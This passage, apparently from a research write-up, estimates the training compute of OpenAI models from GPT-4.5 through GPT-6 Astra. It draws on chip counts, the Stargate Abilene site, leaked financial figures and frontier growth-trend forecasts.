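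Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had consistently outperformed OpenAI's at coding, which threatened OpenAI's revenue. Larger pretraining runs had not closed the gap. A report summarised in TechRadar's *OpenAI’s next-gen Orion model is hitting a serious bottleneck* had already described coding as a weak point of the model that became GPT-4.5, and its launch scores confirmed this. Coding also suits reinforcement learning, since a program can run the tests. Shortly before GPT-5's release, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Shines in Coding Tasks* that someone who had used the model had an enthusiastic first reaction.

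The delays and Anthropic's lead in coding are well documented. Epoch AI infers that they determined GPT-5's size. Transformer similarly argues that OpenAI could have waited another year for a larger model, but could release a better reasoning model by the summer.

### The cost of serving users

A small model is also cheaper to run, and GPT-5 was to be the default model for all ChatGPT users. Epoch AI mentions this as a further reason but doubts how much it mattered, because OpenAI could have reduced the cost and time of serving users by training a large model and distilling it into a small one.

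This doubt matters less than it seems. Even if OpenAI had distilled GPT-5 from a larger model, GPT-5's own training run would still have been small because of serving costs.

The sums involved suggest that serving costs mattered a good deal. OpenAI's audited accounts leaked in June 2026, and Zitron published the main figures, which the Financial Times had verified, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. OpenAI paid Microsoft $6.05 billion in 2025 under "cost of revenue", the heading for the expense of providing the product. Serving ChatGPT users and developers probably accounts for most of it. If a larger default model had doubled the cost of each token, OpenAI would have spent several billion dollars more over a full year, many times the likely cost of GPT-4.5's entire training run.

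OpenAI was also short of chips for serving users, regardless of how much it was willing to pay. A week and a half after GPT-5's release, Fortune (2025) reported Altman saying that OpenAI had better models but lacked the capacity to offer them. He didn't say which models or how large they were, but his remark is the most direct evidence from OpenAI that capacity limited the models it released.

### What the chips allowed

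To follow the hundredfold rule, GPT-5 would have needed at least 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, which fits the company's own figures for electrical power. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI shows clear compute and revenue scaling to soothe investor worries* gives the company's computing capacity as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. The 2024 figure works out to 1,200 watts for each of the 500,000 chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling add several hundred more.

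The table shows how many H100s a 90-day run would occupy at 40 percent utilization with 16-bit arithmetic. It treats the whole fleet as H100s, although some of the chips were older. If 44 percent of the compute went to serving users, 280,000 chips were left for everything else.

| Training run | FLOP | H100s for 90 days | Share of the fleet | Share of chips not serving users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
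| As large as GPT-4.5 (middle estimate) | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 75,000 | 15% | 27% |
| Transformer's figure for a GPT-5 on trend | 10²⁷ | 325,000 | 65% | 116% |
| 100 times GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁷ | 680,000 | 137% | 244% |

A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would therefore have needed more chips than OpenAI had left after serving users. Transformer's own estimate is a little lower, at around half the fleet for three months. Using 8-bit arithmetic could nearly halve the number of chips needed, and a longer run would reduce it further. You's minimum of 200,000 chips is possible only with 8-bit arithmetic or a longer run. Even then, OpenAI would have had few chips left for experiments, and You said that committing so much of the fleet to one run "would be pretty irresponsible".

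OpenAI could not add hardware fast enough to keep following the hundredfold rule. As You told Transformer, releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years would take a tenfold increase in capacity each year, which he considered unrealistic. OpenAI's power capacity was growing about threefold a year. At that pace, it would grow 15-fold in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer chips do more calculation per watt, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

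But the shortage explains only why GPT-5 was not several times larger than GPT-4.5. A second run of GPT-4.5's size would have taken about a quarter of the chips that weren't serving users. OpenAI could have done that if it had thought the result was worth diverting those chips from its other research.

### Where the rest of the compute went

OpenAI spent more on research even as it used less compute for GPT-5's final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

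The 2024 figure comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September of that year, so it includes a forecast for the last quarter. Epoch AI added two items from press reports about those documents: $3 billion for training, and $1 billion for research compute whose cost OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it counted the second item as $2 billion. If OpenAI was spreading the cost over four years, the total is $7 billion.

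OpenAI spent most of the 2024 sum of $5 billion on experiments. The final training runs from that period included GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, the first reasoning models and the video model Sora Turbo. If every input is at the top of Epoch AI's ranges and three updates each cost as much as GPT-4o itself, the final runs total about $2 billion, or about 40% of the $5 billion. The middle estimates give a far smaller share.

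Chen described the same pattern in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). He said more compute goes into exploration than into "training the actual artifact", meaning the model OpenAI releases. Every month or two, he and a colleague rank about 300 research projects and decide how many chips each one gets, so a large final run competes with all of them for chips.

The leaked accounts show that the growth in 2025 was at least as fast as projected. Total R&D spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, and TechSpot points out that it exceeded OpenAI's revenue in both years. These totals include salaries and other expenses besides compute. The closest figure for compute alone is the $10.59 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft for R&D in 2025, which Zitron thinks was most likely for training models. OpenAI also used other cloud suppliers that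 year, so its R&D compute probably cost more than the projected $9 billion. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, advised some caution about the figures until OpenAI publishes its own accounts.

GPT-5's final run, at about $170 million, would be under 2 percent of the projected budget for 2025, compared with 8 percent of the 2024 budget for GPT-4.5's run. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, once experiments are included. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this, because the budget also paid for image and video models and for research that contributed to neither GPT model. The figures do show that OpenAI was not economising on compute when it made the final run smaller.

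### Trouble with pretraining

Epoch AI presents the smaller run as a sensible choice between two methods that both worked. Kourabi and Patel suggest instead that OpenAI relied on post-training partly because its pretraining was not going well. In January 2026 they wrote that OpenAI had now "fixed their pretraining problems", and that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google had gained a great deal from larger pretraining runs in the meantime.

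Chen's December 2025 interview gives this some support. He said OpenAI had spent the last half year "supercharging" its pretraining and assembling a "superstar team" for it. That means the effort began around June 2025, too late to do much for GPT-5, which was released in August. He did not say that anything had gone wrong before, but the decision to rebuild the team suggests that it had not been doing well.

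Two facts count against failure as the main explanation. First, OpenAI had turned to reasoning long before GPT-4.5 proved disappointing. Chen dates the decision to more than two years before the interview, and told Latent Space that colleagues had asked why the company should pursue something new when it already had "a machine that works". Second, other developers had also kept their best models fairly small. According to Epoch AI, most leading models from the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Some developers trained larger models, but these were not clearly better; Epoch AI gives Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth as an example.

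The two explanations are compatible, since difficulties with pretraining would have made post-training even more attractive. GPT-4.5 scored about as well as expected from its compute, so OpenAI's pretraining was still working. The cost advantage of post-training is enough to explain why OpenAI focused on it, and the pretraining problems may explain why OpenAI did so little to scale up both at once.

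### How long post-training could stay cheap

Post-training could improve models for little extra compute only because it was such a small part of the total, and developers were scaling it up very fast. The usual figure, tenfold growth every four months, comes from a chart that OpenAI showed when it launched o3 in April 2025, four months after o1. The chart shows o3 with ten times o1's training compute. The presenters didn't say whether this meant all training or only the reasoning stage, but Epoch AI is confident it meant the latter. The earliest version of o1 on the chart has about one ten-thousandth of o3's compute, and no model with so little total training compute could have scored as well as that one did on a hard mathematics competition.

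The next table starts with post-training at 1 percent of pretraining and continues the growth at the same rate. The last column assumes 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining, the amount that Epoch AI's median estimate implies for GPT-5.

| Months | Post-training as a share of pretraining | Increase in total compute over the previous four months | Total compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
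| 4 | 10% | 9% | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 8 | 100% | 82% | 7.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 12 | 1,000% | 450% | 3.9 × 10²⁶ |

The first tenfold increase adds little to the run's total compute, and the second nearly doubles it. The third takes the total above the middle estimate for GPT-4.5. A fourth would bring it to about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would occupy more than a million H100s for 90 days even at the utilization typical of pretraining.

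The initial ratio of reinforcement learning compute to pretraining compute is uncertain. DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning used about 20 percent as much compute as its base model's pretraining. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI considered anything from 1 to 30 percent plausible. If OpenAI began at 10 percent instead of 1, reinforcement learning would use as much compute as pretraining after four months instead of eight. The growth rate is just as uncertain, because it was estimated from only two models, using their release dates rather than their training dates.

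Neither uncertainty changes the outcome by more than a few months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that companies were at a "crossover point" where spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on reinforcement learning brought huge gains. He wrote that they were working to raise this spending to hundreds of millions of dollars, and then billions. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that developers including OpenAI and Anthropic said early that year that they could sustain this rate of growth for one or two years at most.

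Some of the early gains also came from improvements that a developer can make only once. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, gave an example in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. The first version of o1 could not use tools such as web search while it reasoned, but o3 could. He called the addition "pretty obvious" and said the team had wanted it since training o1.

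Once post-training uses as much compute as pretraining, tripling it doubles the compute for the whole run. Epoch AI expects post-training to grow from then on only as fast as overall training compute, about fourfold a year, and a developer has to weigh more post-training against more pretraining at a similar cost. For this reason, Epoch AI forecast less than two months after GPT-5's release that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

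## Larger runs again: from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra

In September 2025, Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and called the training run behind it its largest ever. The company gave a minimum number of chips but no total in FLOP. With ordinary assumptions about the run's length and efficiency, that many chips would perform about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the middle estimate for GPT-4.5.

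### Epoch AI's reasons and doubts

Besides the rising cost of post-training, Epoch AI pointed to OpenAI's growing supply of chips. Altman had promised "well over 1 million GPUs" by the end of 2025, though Epoch AI thought that number included older chips such as the A100. The first site of Stargate, OpenAI's programme of giant data centers, was opening in stages in Abilene, Texas. OpenAI's compute had kept growing while its training runs stayed small, so it could quickly make up the lost growth in run size.

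Epoch AI also explained how the forecast could fail. OpenAI might run short of good text for pretraining, or of environments for reinforcement learning, the simulated tasks in which a model practises and receives a score. It was unclear what "training compute" should include when one model helps to train another. And even if growth returned to its earlier pace, Epoch AI thought that pace might not last long.

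### GPT-5.5 and its new base model

OpenAI first had to fix its pretraining. In December 2025, according to Wallstreetcn, The Information reported that OpenAI was developing a newly pretrained model, codenamed Garlic, with fixes for bugs found in earlier runs. Mark Chen reportedly told his team that OpenAI had solved key problems in pretraining. The improvements let a smaller model hold knowledge that had required a larger one, and OpenAI was already using what it had learned to build a bigger model.

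GPT-5.5, codenamed Spud, came out on 23 April 2026. Earlier that month OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud as "a new base, as a new pre-train" that drew on about two years of research. OpenAI therefore did not build GPT-5.5 on the GPT-4o-era base model that, according to SemiAnalysis, it had used for GPT-5. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, a SemiAnalysis article (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026), called GPT-5.5 OpenAI's first increase in pretraining scale since GPT-4.5, leaving Garlic aside. The article did not say whether the run was larger than GPT-4.5's.

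GPT-5.5's price also suggests that it is a bigger model than GPT-5. OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, respectively four times and three times GPT-5's prices. GPT-4.5 had cost 15 times as much as GPT-5.5 for input and 5 times as much for output, but it ran on older, slower chips.

OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) says the company trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene on Nvidia's GB200 systems. Each system is a rack that connects 72 Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100's. Nvidia described a cluster of 100,000 such GPUs that had completed "multiple large-scale training runs", and called GPT-5.5 the product of that infrastructure "running at full strength".

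Kan and colleagues, however, wrote that only GPT-5.5's post-training took place on the cluster, and that it never reached 100,000 chips. They gave no source, but if they are right, the model's total compute is much lower than Nvidia's description suggests.

Suppose that reinforcement learning occupied half the cluster for 90 days. At 12.5 percent utilization, the midpoint of Epoch AI's range for this kind of training, that comes to:

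50,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.125 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

To match the middle estimate for GPT-4.5, 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, GPT-5.5 would then have needed another 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining. That is about half of GPT-4.5's pretraining and three times what Epoch AI's median implies for GPT-5. If OpenAI had instead pretrained GPT-5.5 on the whole cluster for 90 days, the total would have been almost 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-5.5 may therefore have been the first OpenAI model to use more compute than GPT-4.5, but the evidence is too limited to be confident.

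### How many chips Abilene had

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* uses satellite and drone images, permits and company statements to date the site's growth. It gives the site's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total speed. The GPU counts below assume that each building holds 50,000 GPUs, which is Epoch AI's figure for the first building.

| Operational by about | Buildings | GPUs | H100-equivalents |
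|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 50,000 | 127,000 |
| 24 December 2025 | 2 | 100,000 | 255,000 |
| 23 May 2026 | 4 | 200,000 | 509,000 |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 300,000 | 764,000 |
| 1 November 2026 | 8 | 400,000 | 1,019,000 |

Abilene therefore had about 100,000 GPUs when GPT-5.5 came out. The day before the release, Oracle, which owns the chips, wrote that 200 megawatts were in operation there, which matches two buildings.

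Some outside estimates put the cluster a little higher, at about 112,000 chips. But in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that Astra, released more than four months after GPT-5.5, was "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs". That seems to rule out a 112,000-chip run for GPT-5.5.

The higher number, 112,000, could still be right for the chips installed. Epoch AI estimates that the computing equipment in the first two buildings uses 206 megawatts. That is 2.06 kilowatts per chip for 100,000 chips and 1.84 for 112,000, including each chip's share of the servers and network, and the two figures are too close to show which count is correct. OpenAI would also have kept some chips as spares or used them for other work. If it set aside one in nine, a cluster of 112,000 would have had about 99,600 left for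 the run.

Brockman's remark fits Kan and colleagues' account of GPT-5.5. It does not contradict Nvidia outright, because a 100,000-GPU cluster can complete several large runs without using all its chips for any one of them. The remark also means that GPT-4.5's run can't have used more than 100,000 H100s, which is the top of the range Epoch AI had already given.

### What OpenAI disclosed about Astra

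Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra came from the company's largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the number at "~100K+", according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026). The PC Gamer article calls them server racks, but Huang must have meant GPUs, since 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs.

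The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't give their size. Stratechery asked Brockman whether Astra was a new pretraining run and whether OpenAI would release its size or architecture. He said the company was not discussing such details and gave the number of GPUs instead. That number doesn't show how long the run lasted or how OpenAI divided it between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

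"Largest" is ambiguous too. OpenAI may have meant the total amount of computation or only the number of chips working together. Only the first meaning would settle the comparison with GPT-4.5 without an estimate.

### An estimate for Astra

The hardware formula needs a speed for each chip. Epoch AI equates 50,000 of Abilene's GPUs with 127,000 H100s, so each is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, or 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. If the run used 100,000 of them for 90 days at 35 percent utilization, the total is:

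100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is about 32 times GPT-4's compute. The chip count comes from OpenAI, and the utilization is the one used above for GPT-4.5. The 90 days are an assumption, and 8-bit arithmetic would at most double the result. The next table shows how the estimate changes with training length and arithmetic precision.

| Length of the run | 16-bit (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4.5 (middle estimate) | 8-bit (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4.5 (middle estimate) |
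|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 1 | 4.5 × 10²⁶ | 2 |
| 60 days | 4.5 × 10²⁶ | 2 | 9.1 × 10²⁶ | 4 |
| 90 days | 6.8 × 10²⁶ | 3 | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 6 |
| 120 days | 9.1 × 10²⁶ | 4 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 8 |

Astra's training run probably didn't last much longer than four months. Abilene reached 100,000 GPUs around Christmas 2025, and OpenAI needed many of them for GPT-5.5 until about the end of March. Wallstreetcn reports that by early August, Astra was far enough along for OpenAI to postpone its release over safety concerns. That leaves about 130 days for the run. If it needed noticeably more than 100,000 GPUs, it could have reached full size only when the third and fourth buildings opened in late May, about 11 weeks before the postponement. Some of the pretraining may also have happened at another site, since the statements about Abilene don't rule that out.

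The chips also allow a rough estimate of the cost. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Abilene's first two buildings at $7.8 billion. If OpenAI's partners spread this cost evenly over four years, 90 days' use of both buildings comes to about $480 million, before electricity and staff. The middle estimate for GPT-4.5 was $390 million at rental prices, so OpenAI probably got about three times as much compute for Astra's run at a similar cost.

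No independent estimate of Astra's compute has appeared. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists its publications from early November to early December 2026. They include a test of how well a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, does real office work, but nothing on the training compute of any GPT-6 model.

### Could Astra have used less than GPT-4.5?

At 35 percent utilization, 100,000 Blackwell GPUs would match the middle estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute in 30 days. The highest inputs for GPT-4.5 give 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Astra's cluster would pass after about 65 days. Even Nesov's figure of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for an 8-bit version of GPT-4.5 is slightly below the 90-day estimate for Astra at 16 bits. If both models had used 8-bit arithmetic, Astra's training compute would have been well above GPT-4.5's.

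The total could be lower if the run on more than 100,000 chips was mainly reinforcement learning, as SemiAnalysis believes happened on a smaller scale with GPT-5.5. At 12.5 percent utilization, the cluster would produce 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 60 days and 2.4 × 10²⁶ in 90, before adding pretraining. With only 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining, as in the median estimate for GPT-5, the 60-day total would be 2.0 × 10²⁶, just short of GPT-4.5, and the 90-day total would exceed it.

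The 60-day case requires OpenAI to have built its largest run on a base model that took no more compute to pretrain than GPT-5's. That is unlikely, because OpenAI did a new pretraining run for GPT-5.5 and the launch post mentions large investments in pretraining. If Astra's pretraining used even half as much compute as GPT-4.5's, 60 days of reinforcement learning would bring its total above the middle estimate for GPT-4.5.

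The total could also be lower if the run was very short or utilization was far below the usual range. Stratechery's interviewer had heard that the new Nvidia hardware was hard to get working and that this had delayed very large models, and Brockman agreed. But it would have been odd for OpenAI to present the run as its largest if such problems had cut the total by two thirds. Astra almost certainly used more training compute than GPT-4.5, most likely between two and six times as much.

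### How Epoch AI's forecast turned out

Epoch AI was therefore right about GPT-6, although its forecast would have been harder to judge if OpenAI had chosen another name. The Information reported at the start of August 2026 that OpenAI had not decided whether to call Astra GPT-6 or give it another number in the GPT-5 series. Epoch AI had used "GPT-6" to mean the next flagship model, which could also describe GPT-5.5. The forecast may still be right if applied to GPT-5.5, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it.

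Epoch AI's explanation for its forecast also holds up reasonably well. It had said that growth could come from pretraining, reinforcement learning or both. GPT-5.5 had a new and larger pretraining run, and its post-training needed a good part of what was then OpenAI's newest cluster. For Astra, OpenAI credits both stages. A shortage of text or training environments did not prevent a larger run, although it may have kept it smaller than OpenAI wanted.

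How training compute is defined now matters more. OpenAI told reporters that Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training, and those supervisors use compute too. Reading a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so a supervisor as large as Astra that read everything Astra wrote during reinforcement learning would increase that stage's compute by up to a third. Brockman also said that much of Astra's compute went to safety and alignment, but didn't say whether he meant the final run or separate experiments and tests.

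The forecast concerned only whether compute would exceed GPT-4.5's, a modest standard. At 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Astra would still be below the 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP that the hundredfold rule implied for GPT-5.

### Doug, Bel and 400,000 chips

OpenAI has probably prepared or begun larger runs since, but most information about them is rumour. On 9 July 2026, SemiAnalysis told its clients in a note that OpenAI was working on a "much larger model" codenamed Doug (later published in Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026, *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*).

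Later reports disagree about what Doug was. On 9 August, an X user called ChrisGPT claimed that Doug would be OpenAI's largest pretraining run, was separate from GPT-6, and would come out by November. *ChatGPT新模型Bel被曝预训练完成，参数高达10万亿* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, instead described Doug as the base model for Astra. The article's account fits better with OpenAI's statement in September that Astra came from its largest run. ChrisGPT's claim and OpenAI's statement could both be true only if Doug was still unfinished in September, or if OpenAI was counting only released models.

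凤凰网's *AI竞赛升温* (2026), on the same site, repeated another X account's claims about Doug's successor, Bel. The account said that OpenAI had finished pretraining Bel by 26 August, that the model had more than 10 trillion parameters, and that OpenAI wanted to use it as the base for models after GPT-6. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

Even if the parameter count is right, it is a poor guide to training compute, because models differ in the share of parameters that are active for each token. That share is about 16 percent in the leaked design of GPT-4 and 3 percent in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026. Training a model with 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP with GPT-4's share and 1.8 × 10²⁶ with DeepSeek's. The first figure is above the 90-day estimate for Astra, and the second is below the middle estimate for GPT-4.5.

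The hardware for a larger run is better documented. According to PC Gamer, Huang said there were plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for what comes after Astra. The eight buildings at Abilene together have the same capacity. On 10 September 2026, Oracle said it had delivered six of them, with about 300,000 GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that the last two were ready by 1 November, but it based that date on the pace of construction at the earlier buildings, without confirmation from Oracle.

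A 90-day run on 400,000 of these chips, at 35 percent utilization and with 16-bit arithmetic, would perform 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is four times the estimate for Astra and about 130 times GPT-4's compute. If OpenAI had started such a run on 1 November using the entire site, the run would finish at the end of January 2027. By 5 December it would have completed about 1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than the 90-day estimate for Astra.

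GPT-6.2 Astra can't have come from a run of that kind. Epoch AI published its test of the model on 17 November, when even the six-building site had existed for less than ten weeks, too short for a full pretraining run followed by post-training and safety tests. OpenAI more likely continued training Astra's base model, or used another that it had pretrained by the summer, as the rumours about Bel would suggest. The version numbers of GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 are no help in deciding which it did, since GPT-5.5 had a new base model even though its number rose only slightly.

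## Projecting training compute from this sequence

OpenAI's estimated training compute rose about tenfold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, fell by more than three quarters with GPT-5, and then rose about fourteenfold with GPT-6 Astra. The growth rate calculated from these four models depends heavily on which two are compared. Forecasters therefore usually start from the frontier trend, the growth rate that Epoch AI fits to the largest models of all developers and puts at 4 to 5 times a year. This trend is based on much more data, but extrapolating it gave about 20 times the compute that GPT-5 probably used, because GPT-5's training run was not among the largest in the industry.

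### How Epoch AI fits the frontier trend

Epoch AI works from a database of more than 3,500 models. It counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute at its release. For language models, its recent analyses use the five largest. The threshold rises as developers train larger models, so a run that qualified in 2023 might be far too small in 2026.

Epoch AI then fits a straight line to the logarithm of compute:

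log₁₀ C = α + βt

Here C is a model's training compute, t is its publication date in years, and α and β are fitted constants. Compute grows by a factor of 10ᵝ each year, so a β of 0.7 means growth of about 5 times a year. Using the logarithm stops the few largest models from dominating the fit, because a doubling counts the same at any size.

The slope depends partly on which models are in the sample. To measure this, Epoch AI draws a new sample of the same size from the same models, with some repeated and others left out, and fits the line again. It does this many times and takes the middle 90 percent of the slopes as the interval.

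Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* applied this method to 42 language models released since 2020 and estimated that training compute grew by a factor of 4.8 a year, with a 90 percent interval from 4.1 to 5.6. Publication date alone explained 91 percent of the variation in the logarithm of compute. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave the growth since 2020 as 5 times a year, a doubling every 5.2 months. Its summary of key findings gives the interval as 4 to 6.

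The choice of models and period affects the estimated growth rate more than these intervals suggest. In an analysis of data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that the training compute of the ten largest models of any kind had grown 5.3 times a year since 2010. When it allowed the slope to change once, growth slowed around 2018 to 4.2 times a year. That result excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing programs that used most of their training compute on simulated games. Including them lowered recent growth to 3.3 times a year. Training compute for language models had grown 9.5 times a year since 2017, but growth for the ten largest language models slowed to about 5 times a year after mid-2020, once they had caught up with the largest models in other fields. Epoch AI summarised overall growth as 4 to 5 times a year.

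The interval reflects random errors in individual estimates, which scatter the points around the line. It does not reflect errors that all recent estimates share, and recent estimates are the least reliable. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025.

A line fitted to seven years of data also responds slowly to a change in growth. Suppose frontier models had appeared evenly from the start of 2020 to the end of 2026, and their compute had grown fivefold a year until mid-2025 and then stopped growing. The fitted rate would still be 4.1 times a year, inside the interval Epoch AI reports. The frontier trend is therefore good evidence of average growth since 2020 but poor evidence of growth in the past year.

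### How forecasts for GPT-5 turned out

The trend fits the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 well. Epoch AI started from GPT-3, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, and extended the line to March 2023. Growth of 4 times a year gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and growth of 5 times gives 3 × 10²⁵, on either side of the estimate for GPT-4. However, this test was done in hindsight, and GPT-4 was among the models used to calculate those rates. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models in general and 6.9 times for frontier models. Those rates put GPT-4 between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a wide range that contains the estimate.

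Forecasters had two simple ways to estimate GPT-5's training compute. Assuming a hundredfold increase with each full version number gave about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Extending the frontier trend from GPT-4 to August 2025 gave about 10²⁷ FLOP, which was also the AI Futures Project's forecast.

Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, were more cautious. In June 2025, in the market *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?*, they gave a 60 percent chance that the training run would use more than 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and an 11 percent chance that it would use less than 1.5 × 10²⁶. One commenter extrapolated from xAI's Grok 3, which Epoch AI had estimated in February at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Assuming that compute doubled every five months and that GPT-5 came out four to seven months after Grok 3, the commenter projected about 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5.

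| Forecast for GPT-5 | FLOP | Multiple of Epoch AI's median (5 × 10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| Hundredfold rule | 2 × 10²⁷ | 40 |
| Frontier trend from GPT-4 | 1 × 10²⁷ | 20 |
| Middle of the Manifold market | 7 × 10²⁶ | 13 |

All of these forecasts are too high, even allowing for the uncertainty about GPT-5. The 80 percent range calculated earlier ends at 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and even the market's middle value is about five times that. To their credit, the traders spread their bets and gave a 10 percent chance to the range that starts at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

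The trend predicted the industry's largest training run much better than it predicted GPT-5's. When GPT-5 came out, the largest run with a public estimate was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half of what the trend implied. The larger error came from assuming that OpenAI's next main model would have one of the world's largest training runs, as GPT-3 and GPT-4 had. The fitted line did not imply that this would continue with GPT-5.

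The hundredfold rule had a different weakness, since it ignores time and hardware. A forecaster who checked OpenAI's chip supply could have ruled out a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but could not have predicted that GPT-5 would use less training compute than GPT-4.5.

### Growth rates within the GPT series

The yearly growth between two models depends on their compute, C₁ and C₂, and the number of years t between them:

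growth per year = (C₂ ÷ C₁)^(1/t)

The next table applies this from GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023, with GPT-4.5 at ten times GPT-4's compute, GPT-5 at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Astra at 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The last two columns show how much compute each model would have used if OpenAI had followed the frontier trend after GPT-4.

| Model | Years after GPT-4 | Multiple of GPT-4 | Growth per year | FLOP at 4 times a year | FLOP at 5 times a year |
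|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 1.96 | 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.9 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-5 | 2.40 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.47 | 33 | 2.7 | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 5.6 × 10²⁷ |

All three fall below even the line for growth of 4 times a year. Astra, OpenAI's largest run, used about a quarter of the compute that rate would have produced, and about an eighth of what growth of 5 times a year would have produced.

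Errors in the compute estimates can change these growth rates considerably, especially over short periods. If the compute ratio between two models t years apart is off by a factor of k, the yearly rate is off by a factor of k^(1/t). A tenfold error changes the rate by a factor of 2.6 over 2.4 years, but only 1.26 over ten years. The 80 percent range for GPT-4.5 gives growth of 2.5 to 4.5 times a year since GPT-4. The range for GPT-5 gives 1.0 to 2.1, and Astra's most likely range, two to six times GPT-4.5's compute, gives 2.4 to 3.3.

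These figures assume that GPT-4's compute is known. Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of 31 in either direction, so the growth rate from GPT-4 to Astra could be anywhere from 1.0 to 7.4 times a year. A more realistic error of a factor of two would change the rate to 2.2 or 3.3 times a year.

The dates are also uncertain because a model can be released long after it is trained. OpenAI probably finished pretraining GPT-4.5 in September 2024, five months before its release. Using that date shortens the interval since GPT-4's release to 18 months and raises the growth rate from 3.2 to 4.6 times a year. But GPT-4 also existed before its release, and if that gap was about half a year, using training dates for both models would bring the rate back to almost exactly 3.2. Mixing a training date with a release date can therefore make growth falsely appear to accelerate.

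The projection depends most on which model it starts from. Epoch AI lists GPT-2 at 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP in February 2019 and GPT-3 at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, so the comparison can start from either of these earlier models.

| Starting from | Growth per year to GPT-5 | Growth per year to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-3 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | falling | 2.2 |
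| GPT-5 | | 12 |

The GPT series is slightly ahead of the frontier trend when measured from GPT-2 and well behind it when measured from GPT-4. The early growth is a poor guide to the future because part of it was catching up. Language models in 2019 were still small compared with what the largest developers could afford, and GPT-3 closed most of that gap. The growth rate of 12 times a year from GPT-5 to Astra is equally misleading because GPT-5 is an unusually low starting point.

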